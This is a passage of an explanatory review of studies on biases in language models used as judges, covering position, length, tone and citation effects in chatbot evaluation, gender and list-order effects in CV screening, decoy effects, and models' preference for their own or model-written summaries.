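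GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties, including every comparison in which GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. In both cases GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but the often-quoted "over 80%" covers only the comparisons with a clear winner. Among those, agreement ranged from about 70% when the two chatbots were similarly good to nearly 100% when one was much better.

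### Order and length in 2023

To measure position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, which gave them pairs of similar answers. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%. Only GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for most pairs (65%). When the researchers changed the labels on the answers, they found that Claude-v1 also favoured "Assistant A". The judges showed these biases even though the prompt warned against both.

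The test deliberately used answers so similar that even people could not always tell them apart. Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but quadrupled the cost of each request. Zheng and colleagues cautioned that a consistent judge may still be inaccurate.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for length bias with 23 answers that contained a numbered list, adding a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. The data were too limited to determine whether the judges also preferred their own answers.

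### Working through the order swap

On one question, about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first and called it more detailed. It cited advice on dress code and language when GPT-3.5's answer was first, and advice on titles and eye contact when the first answer was from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Both explanations cited real features of the answers, so a reader who saw only one explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

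The usual remedy is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Suppose a judge compares chatbots X and Y on 100 questions. It picks X's answer in both orders for 35 questions and Y's in both orders for 25. For the other 40 it picks whichever answer comes first, so its two verdicts conflict.

| | X wins | Y wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 75 | 25 | 0 |
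| Y always first | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Both orders, conflicts scored as ties | 35 | 25 | 40 |

If the judge model compares the answers in only one order, chatbot X either wins easily or loses clearly, depending on which order is used. If it compares them in both orders and a tie counts as half a win, X scores 55 and Y scores 45, so neither chatbot gains from its position. This is good enough for ranking two chatbots over many questions.

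The judge is no more reliable than before, though. It still gives no usable verdict on 40 of the 100 questions, and some of those may have a clearly better answer. An employer choosing between two applicants has only one comparison to make, and a tie doesn't help them choose. Assigning the order at random, which Zheng and colleagues describe as the more aggressive option, also removes the average advantage, but chance then decides the result for those 40 pairs.

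Most of the hiring experiments described earlier used single scoring, so position bias can't explain their gaps.

### Popular opinion, fake citations and tone

Later test sets added more cues. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve biases and introduces CALM, which tests for each one automatically. CALM makes one change to the answers or the instructions and checks whether the verdict stays the same. It may add a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, cite an invented book, have another model rewrite an answer in an angry or cheerful tone, or insert an irrelevant detail, such as that an assistant loves pasta with homemade tomato sauce.

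The share of unchanged verdicts, which Ye and colleagues call the robustness rate, can mislead because it counts random changes between identical requests as bias. The result also depends on which answer contains the cue. If a judge model marks down answers with invented citations, and the test adds such citations only to the worse answer, the bias looks like good judgement.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) corrected both problems when they repeated nine of the tests in October 2026. They sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. With Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, swapping the answers changed about 15% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changed 9%, so the swap itself accounted for about 6 percentage points. They also added padding and citations to the better answer as well as the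 worse one.

The next table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond those that changed through repetition alone. The first two judges were in CALM's original panel, and the other five date from 2026.

| Judge | Answers swapped | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Claimed majority | Fake citation on better answer | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 16 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
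| GPT-4o | 21 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 29 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 31 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 35 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 29 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 26 | 35 |

The newer judges are much less sensitive to order and mostly ignore claims about what other people think, but they react at least as strongly as the older ones to tone and citations. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. One rewritten answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", which many people would also mark down. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so the researchers don't attribute the whole drop to tone.

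GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when the answer included a fake citation, while GPT-4o and all five judges from 2026 chose it less often. Effects unrelated to race or gender can therefore also reverse between generations of models. Because the citations were fake and some were implausible, the newer judges may have been right to mark those answers down. A test with real citations would show whether they are biased against citations in general.

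Lukassen and colleagues also tested identity by adding notes such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" to the prompt. The other notes covered women, refugees, Muslims, gay people and people with HIV. Among the 2026 judges, these notes changed at most 2 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did, about the same as a note describing the assistant as a software engineer. As the researchers warn, this is weak evidence about hiring. A note about a chatbot's identity is unusual, whereas a name is an ordinary part of a résumé.

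### How far position bias has faded

The best evidence that position bias has faded in chat models is the fall in changed verdicts from 37 and 21 to between 1 and 6. All seven judges received the same answers and an instruction to ignore order, worded much like the one from 2023, so the improvement comes from the models rather than from a better warning.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B in 2025 and calls their position bias negligible, but measured it on pairs of identical answers, for which a judge can declare a tie. The judges from 2023 also passed that test, despite their strong bias when the answers were similar but not identical. When Soumik's judges saw real pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and conflicting verdicts were scored as ties,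 the share of ties rose by 8 to 17 percentage points, so order still affected a fair number of verdicts.

Position bias remains common in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Most are language models trained further for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them and found that swapping the order of the answers changed between 8% and 24% of verdicts. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the chat models from 2026, so companies may well use them to screen large numbers of documents.

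Outside the tests of tone and of citations on the better answer, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. This fits the hiring tests, in which names seemed to matter most for borderline applicants. Tone, however, reversed about half of even the most confident verdicts.

A good judge gives stable scores, but it should also change them when the evidence changes. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) asked 26 models to score answers to questions about images, then to score them again with each image replaced by a black rectangle. The scores should have dropped sharply, because nothing was left to support the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell on average 91% of the way to the minimum, but GPT-5.1's fell only 19% of the way.

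### Padding and completeness

A judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to more useful information or just to more words. Soumik used two tests to distinguish these. In one, a model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. The other test used 25 thorough answers, each cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was better.

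| Judge | Preference for the longer version when expansion added no facts | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Three of the five judges favoured longer answers even when the extra words added nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version, but it always chose a complete answer over an incomplete one. Its preference for less padding was a net difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. The expansion step also sometimes produced a text shorter than the original, so not every pair tested padding.

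The judges from 2026 penalised padding more clearly. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, the typical judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 85%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 86% to 95%. Gemini 3.8 Flash penalised padding, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured longer answers in the earlier study. The two tests differ too much to prove a change, since the 2026 prompt told judges to ignore length and did not allow ties.

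Whether this dislike counts as a bias is debatable. Repetition wastes the reader's time, and a judge may reasonably mark it down. In this test, however, the alternative was an answer that a model had written to be less clear, such as one that ends its calculation of a pen's price with "a dollar, dude". There are no human ratings to show which fault people would mind more.

### Which remedies worked

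Soumik tested several remedies on 400 MT-Bench comparisons that people had already judged. These included the order swap and a prompt that asked the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict. The combined method added a scoring rubric to that prompt and ran it in both orders. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human one, with ties included.

| Judge | Simple prompt | Order swap | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
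|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.5, and both gains remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. With only 400 comparisons, the study may have missed gains smaller than 4 to 5 points.

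Some of the benefit from the order swap may come from the extra ties rather than from better judgement. People called 24% of these comparisons a tie, but with the simple prompt every judge except Claude called only 3% or 4% a tie. Scoring conflicting verdicts as ties brings a judge's tie rate closer to the human rate, and some of the new ties will match human verdicts by chance.

The results on LLMBar, a harder set of questions, support this reading. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is only superficially attractive, so a tie is always wrong. The order swap lowered accuracy for all five judges. GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.5% to 76.0% and Llama from 66.5% to 60.0%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% and did not significantly lower any judge's accuracy.

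Typed decision models allow a version of the swap that picks a winner instead of declaring a tie. Lukassen and colleagues averaged each answer's probabilities from the two orders and chose the answer with the higher average, which removes position bias by construction. Accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only one of the eight models had a gain that chance could not easily explain.

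None of the remedies reliably reduced length bias. The combined method increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. GPT-4o, which had been neutral, went from −0.04 to +0.28, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from −0.12 to +0.14.

### Biases that people share

The remedies were judged by agreement with people, so a preference that people share would not count against them. People may share the preference for longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the MT-Bench votes and found that longer answers won more often with both the human voters and GPT-4. That correlation doesn't prove bias, because the better chatbots may also have written longer answers. Saito and colleagues (2023), cited by Lukassen and colleagues, found that models favour long answers more strongly than people do.

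People are sensitive to order too. Zheng and colleagues cite research on position bias in human decisions going back to a 1984 marketing study of multiple-choice questions. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges in an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), which the October study also cites.

In a small test of formatting bias, Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 such pairs, two human readers, one of them Soumik, chose the formatted version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, which suggests that for people the choice was mostly a matter of taste. The models' preference for formatting was strongest for technical and factual questions, where headings and lists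 may help, and weakest for creative writing.

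## Gender and list order in the same choice between two CVs

Position bias also appears when models compare job applicants. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) measured it and gender bias in the same choices. Rozado gave 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to pick the better-qualified candidate. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time.

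### What the two totals imply

Thirteen of the models wrote the test materials, which were ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. For every job description, each model saw the same two CVs for that occupation twice, with the names swapped the second time. This produced 30,690 valid decisions.

In this swap test, a model that judges only the CV chooses each gender once. Women's lead of 13.8 points (56.9 minus 43.1) therefore equals the share of pairs in which a model chose the woman both times minus the share in which it chose the man both times. So in at least about one pair in seven, the model chose the woman regardless of which CV had her name on it.

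The two totals also show how gender and order combine, provided that women came first in half of the decisions. Let a be the chance that a model chooses the woman when she is first, and b the chance when she is second. Women's overall share is the average of the two:

(a + b) / 2 = 0.569

The first-listed candidate wins either when a woman is first and the model chooses her, or when a woman is second and the model rejects her:

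(a + 1 − b) / 2 = 0.635

Solving these gives a = 0.704 and b = 0.434. The men's figures are whatever remains.

| | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70.4% | 43.4% |
| Man | 56.6% | 29.6% |

Being a woman was worth 13.8 points and being first was worth 27. A man listed first therefore beat a woman listed second more often than not. (Women's lead is the same in both columns by arithmetic, because one candidate's gain is always the other's loss.)

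The order effect was larger, but the gender effect was slightly more consistent across models. All 22 models significantly favoured women, while 21 favoured the first candidate and one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second. Gender preference was not clearly related to a model's size or its use of extended reasoning.

List order can't have produced the women's lead, since each gender came first equally often, but it may have hidden part of that lead. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) describes a model that takes the first of two texts 80% of the time and, in the other 20% of cases, picks one kind of text nine times out of ten. That kind of text wins only 58% of the time overall. In Rozado's experiment, suppose the models simply took the first candidate in 27% of decisions. Women would win half of those, so they would have won about 59% of the rest. The hidden part is small here, but it grows quickly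 as the order effect gets stronger.

### Gender fields, neutral labels and pronouns

Adding a line such as "Gender: Female" to each CV raised women's share from 56.9% to 58.9%. Rozado then replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B". The models no longer had any information about gender, but they chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. Twelve models significantly favoured A and two favoured B. An auditor who hid gender in this way would have found a small bias towards men that came entirely from the letters.

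When Rozado assigned each letter to men and women equally often, the gap disappeared in every model. This was bound to happen once nothing in the prompt indicated gender, but it confirms that the women had not received better CVs.

Another test added pronouns after one candidate's name, "he/him" for men and "she/her" for women. Models chose the candidate with pronouns 53.0% of the time, and adding them helped both men and women. The models may have reacted to what listing pronouns suggests about a person, or just to the extra text.

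### Gender and order in other experiments

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) also varied gender and order together, using three small models and CVs at four quality levels. The table shows how often each model chose the first-listed candidate when that candidate was a woman, followed by the figure for a man.

| Quality of both CVs | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
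|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% / 98% | 76% / 34% | 94% / 73% |
| Good | 41% / 6% | 30% / 3% | 96% / 61% |
| Mediocre | 9% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 29% / 1% |
| Weak | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% |

The models tended to choose the first of two strong candidates and the second of two weak ones. This fits Rozado's result, since the CVs in that study were strong, with models rating them above 8 out of 10 on average. An overall count can therefore understate the order effect, because preferences for first and second place partly cancel out.

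Gender made a difference of 20 to 42 points in six of the twelve cells and less than 10 points in the other six. In the cells with small differences, the model chose the CV in the same list position almost every time, so gender could have little effect on the choice. The small differences are therefore only weak evidence that the model had no gender preference.

Averaged over the four levels, the candidate in the favoured position won 84% to 93% of the time, and the woman won about 55% to 61%. For Llama, the paper gives both 72.3% and 86.5% as the favoured position's win rate, and its detailed results support the higher figure. The gap between the effects of order and gender is probably larger than it would be in practice, because the researchers deliberately used pairs in which neither CV consistently won.

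They also used only four names per gender, and individual names mattered. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons (64%), although both are common names for White American men. That preference is as large as many of the gender effects.

Yin and colleagues tested whether list order only settled ties, which would make its effect fairly harmless. They repeated the comparisons at a higher temperature, so that a weak preference could show up in the totals. In five of twelve pairs, the model significantly preferred one CV with both orders combined, in one case by 66% to 34%. At temperature zero, list order could therefore lead a model to pick the less preferred CV.

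*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a follow-up report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, found a smaller order effect in newer models. Rozado asked 20 models to choose between two people for promotions, loans, university places and other benefits. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time and the first-listed person 57.2% of the time, so the two effects were nearly equal. Without an explicit gender field, they chose the woman 54.1% of the time.

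The preferences for women and for the first person listed mostly disappeared when models had to choose someone for an unwelcome outcome, such as a layoff or an eviction. Models chose men for these outcomes 51.3% of the time. The preferences therefore seem to depend on what the model has to decide, since a fixed habit of naming the woman or the first person would have appeared here too.

### Choosing between candidates and rating them

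When the 22 models in the CV study rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61 (Rozado, 2025, *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, preprint). Rozado calls the standardised difference (Cohen's d = 0.09) negligible.

Asking a model to choose between two similar CVs can reveal a preference too small to change its ratings. Suppose the model internally scores one CV at 8.60 and the other at 8.62, and a woman's name adds 0.04. If it gives whole-number ratings, both CVs get a 9 under any name. If it has to choose between a man and a woman, it picks the woman whether her name is on the first CV (8.64 against 8.62) or the second (8.66 against 8.60).

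The result depends on how similar the candidates are. If one CV were a full point better, an extra 0.04 points for the other would not change the choice. If the differences between paired CVs follow a bell curve, an advantage of about a sixth of their standard deviation is enough to give women 56.9% of the choices. That figure therefore applies better to closely matched finalists than to a typical set of applicants.

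Rozado reports a very clear difference in ratings across all the models (a t-statistic of 16.14) but no significant difference in any single model, which is puzzling. If each model contributed about 1,400 comparisons, at least one should have had a t-statistic of 3.4 or more, which would normally remain significant after correction for 22 tests. The tests for individual models may have used the data differently. The average gap is small either way, but the claim that no single model showed a significant gap is doubtful.

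Other studies have found larger gender gaps in ratings, so scoring CVs one at a time does not reliably remove the gender preference. In the Japanese experiment described earlier, Hoffstedde and colleagues found a standardised difference of 0.22 in favour of women, and 0.38 for GPT-4o.

Forcing a choice can also produce preferences that would not otherwise affect anyone. *Beyond the Name* paired résumés containing a section mentioning community activities or interests linked to an ethnic group with copies that left the section out. When the prompt allowed a tie, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie. When it didn't, the models mostly chose the first résumé, and one group's selection rate appeared to be 39% of another's. The paper attributes this gap to order and to a preference for more complete résumés. When the models scored résumés separately, any common difference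 between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

Rozado's swap of names rules out both of those explanations for the women's lead. But the models couldn't declare a tie, and the gap might have been much smaller if they could.

Allowing ties does not always work, though. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pairs of equally qualified candidates. The models often picked one even when they could abstain, and in some occupations, such as software engineering, some of them favoured Black candidates and women. The researchers had reworded one résumé in each pair, whereas the résumés in *Beyond the Name* were identical apart from one section. Models may recognise a tie more easily when most of the text is identical.

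An employer who switches to ratings must still decide how to use them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* had 18 models score 41 versions of a résumé that differed only in details irrelevant to the job. All 41 should have tied for the top score, but on average only about 30% did. If the employer interviews only the top scorers, a one-point difference can exclude someone just as a forced choice would. The paper reports a much larger departure from the ideal for scoring (0.702) than for direct comparison (0.201), but the two numbers are on different scales. The win rate in a direct comparison can't be more than 0.5 away from its ideal of 0.5.

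### Occupations and CVs written by models

The models in Rozado's main experiment chose women more often than men in all 70 occupations, though the difference was not statistically significant for carpenters. The preference tended to be stronger in occupations with more women. Women's share of the selections had a correlation of 0.48 with their share of the US workforce in each job, so the make-up of the workforce accounts for about 23% of the variation between occupations. Stereotypes about who does which job may affect the size of the preference, but they can't explain why the models also favoured women in jobs done mostly by men.

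The CVs limit how far these results apply. Models wrote all the CVs from similar instructions, so they were probably more alike in quality and style than real applicants' CVs. Men and women may also describe the same experience differently, and swapping the names removed any such difference by design. Rozado argues that the close match resembles the last stage of hiring, when an employer is choosing among a few similar finalists. That is reasonable, but employers are more likely to use a model for the first screening of a large pile of CVs.

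### An irrelevant third candidate

A choice between candidates can also depend on who else has applied. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two candidates with opposite strengths, then added a third who was worse than one of them in every respect. For a nursing job, the candidates had the following experience:

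| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The prompt gave the two skills equal importance. The decoy is weaker than the target in both, so no sensible recruiter would hire the decoy, and adding one should not help either of the other candidates. But the decoy is better than the competitor at patient care, so only the target looks better than another candidate in both skills. Psychologists call the resulting boost for the target the attraction effect, and human recruiters show it too.

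Adding the decoy raised the target's chance of selection in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. A long warning that explained the effect and how to avoid it made no significant difference overall. The order of the candidates also strongly influenced the choice, so Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over all six possible orders. In one of those orders, adding the decoy raised the nursing target's chance of selection from almost zero to almost 100%.

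The researchers then used "his" and "her" to give the target and competitor opposite genders, and varied the gender of the decoy. With GPT-3.5, the decoy raised the target's chances mainly when the two had the same gender. A male target almost always gained from a decoy of either gender, but in two jobs a male decoy reduced the chances of a female target who was better than him on both skills. GPT-4 showed no consistent pattern across the six jobs.

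Both models are old, and each candidate's description included little more than two qualifications and a work permit, so the effect may be weaker with full CVs. If it persists, a group with more applicants could gain an advantage because its stronger members have more decoys. A test that compares one man with one woman would not detect this. Applicants could also exploit the effect by sending a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

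## Models that prefer résumés they wrote themselves

Models wrote all the CVs in Rozado's main experiment, and many real applicants now have a model write part of theirs. This could distort screening if LLM judges prefer text that they wrote themselves, a bias called self-preference. Zheng and colleagues looked for it in chatbots' answers in 2023 but had too little data to settle the question. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for it in hiring in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, and most of their models strongly preferred their own summary of a candidate to the one the candidate had written. It is much less clear that the models preferred these summaries because they had written them, since they may prefer model-written text in general.

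### Two summaries of the same person

Xu and colleagues started with a public collection of 2,484 résumés that job seekers wrote before chatbots were common, the same collection Wilson and Caliskan used. They kept the 2,245 that had a usable executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, received each résumé without that paragraph and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Two very small Llama models did the same, to test whether size matters.

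Each model then compared its own summary with a competing summary of the same person, presented in random order, and chose the candidate with the stronger résumé. It did not have the rest of the résumé or a job description.

### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

Let S = 1 mark the summary that the judge wrote, and Y′ = 1 the summary that it chose. The first measure, statistical parity, compares how often the judge chooses each kind:

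P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0)

Every pair contains one summary the judge wrote and one it didn't, so a judge that picks its own 91% of the time picks the other 9%, a gap of 82 points. Against human summaries, eight of the nine models favoured their own by 26 to 98 points. But a fair judge would also show a large gap if the model's summaries really were better.

Equal opportunity tries to remove that ambiguity by looking only at the better text in each pair, marked Y = 1:

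P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

This measure is how often a judge picks the better text when it wrote that text, minus how often it does so when someone else wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) introduced it for chatbot answers. When human voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278 (42.4%). The gap is 52 points, compared with 75 by statistical parity. Some of the remaining gap may come from noise in the votes. If GPT-4's answers were usually better, voters could have chosen badly in a fair share of those 278 cases.

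Xu and colleagues mostly replaced human votes with a regression that compares the two summaries in each pair, controlling for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The coefficient β gives the log odds that a judge picks its own summary when those features match. For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, so the odds are about 10 to 1 and the gap is 10/11 − 1/11, or about 82 percentage points.

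The table uses the same formula for every model. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the models polished the human-written summary instead of writing a new one.

| Judge | Gap for its own new summary, points | Gap for its own polished version, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
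| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The paper's headline range of 67% to 82% covers the first six models. It differs from the share of pairs in which a judge chose its own summary, which would be about 83% to 91%. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), gave 68% to 88%.

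### Whether better writing explains it

The new summaries often contained more information than the human ones. In one of the paper's examples, the human-written summary says the applicant wants a customer service job that suits a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's version mentions a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. All of that was in the résumé, but the judge saw only the summaries. A human recruiter who saw only those two summaries might well have picked GPT-4o's.

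The polishing experiment largely removes the problem of added information, because the models were instructed not to add or delete facts. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 points to 49, so extra information may account for a good part of the original figure, though not all of it. Polishing still improves the writing. For example, GPT-4o added the missing noun "professional" to a summary that began "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic with over 20 years of customer service expertise".

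The regression can't fully separate good writing from self-preference. It controls for features such as word count and pronoun use, which are rough stand-ins for quality. If a model's summaries nearly always differ from human ones on these features, few pairs match, and the estimate depends on extrapolation. The controls could also hide some bias, since a judge might favour its own text because of its vocabulary and tone.

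Human judgement would be a better control, so Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people, three for each of six comparisons, to judge 30 pairs of summaries each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human-written one. This is the paper's best evidence that quality isn't the whole explanation, but the annotators and the models had different tasks. The annotators could read the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, while the models saw only the summaries and chose the stronger candidate. A summary that leaves out a degree could therefore seem fair to an annotator but make the candidate look weaker to a model.

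Employers, too, seem to reward polished applications. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which an algorithmic writing assistant improved job seekers' résumés and increased hiring. But polish is a weak sign of ability in screening once anyone can get it from a chatbot. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed résumés without changing the applicant's competence, and AI-polished prose was among the changes that destabilized models' verdicts most.

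### Summaries by other models

If judges favour their own writing, they should also prefer it to another model's. The results were mixed. A positive number in the table means the judge favoured its own summary.

| Judge and rival writer | New summaries, before controls | New summaries, after controls | Polished summaries, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | +28 | +12.0 | +23.2 |
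| GPT-4o against DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −17.9 | −21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +15.5 | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B against DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 | +1.9 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o against Llama 3.3 70B | +45 | +4.9 | −25.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B against GPT-4o | +1.6 | −3.4 | +33.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's new summaries to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o did so by a wider margin. Xu and colleagues describe DeepSeek as having the strongest and most consistent self-preference, but a simpler reading is that both judges favored DeepSeek's writing.

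Adding the two judges' gaps for each pair of models helps to separate the explanations. If both judges have the same taste, one's gap in favour of its own text equals the other's gap against its own, and the sum is zero. For the polished summaries, the sums are 2.1 points for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, 14.8 for DeepSeek and Llama, and 8.2 for GPT-4o and Llama. The average own-model effect is half of each sum, or about 1 to 7 points, far below the gaps against human text. The annotators' choices revealed no significant self-preference between models either, although the estimates were very imprecise with so few pairs. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) says that models favour their own résumés even over those of competing models, which is too strong a claim for GPT-4o.

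*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a reanalysis of *AI-AI Bias*, points the same way. In the original study, five models described products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between each description and a human one. Żatuchin estimated that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), given how popular each writer was and how much each judge liked model-written text. The models did share a taste that people lacked, as all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The five models are from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

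Newer evidence from medicine does show an own-model effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges gave about the same advantage to other models from their own family.

### The simulated shortlists

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. The judge in each run was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B. It chose a shortlist of four from ten summaries, two for each of five candidates, one written by the candidate and the other by the judge. A neutral judge would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged across the three judges, the model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest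 in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

"60% more likely" would normally mean that model-written summaries took about 2.5 of the four places and human-written ones 1.5. But elsewhere the paper uses the same phrase for a difference in percentage points. If it does so here, 70% of the model-written summaries and 10% of the human-written ones made the shortlist, or 3.5 places to 0.5.

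Both figures depend on an unusual pool of applicants, in which half used the same model as the employer and half used none. Each candidate also competed against a second version of themselves. The judge again received only summaries and had to choose the best fit for "the role", which was never specified. A 50-word summary would probably matter less with full résumés and a real vacancy.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which every applicant uses a model. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models judged the applications on a scale from 1 to 10. The judges broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, they scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those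 by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that applicants can run free on a laptop, 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

Self-preference was small. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above average, and GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 above. The nine judges together also scored these two models' letters above average, by 0.10 and 0.12 respectively, so self-preference accounts for roughly a tenth of a point in each case.

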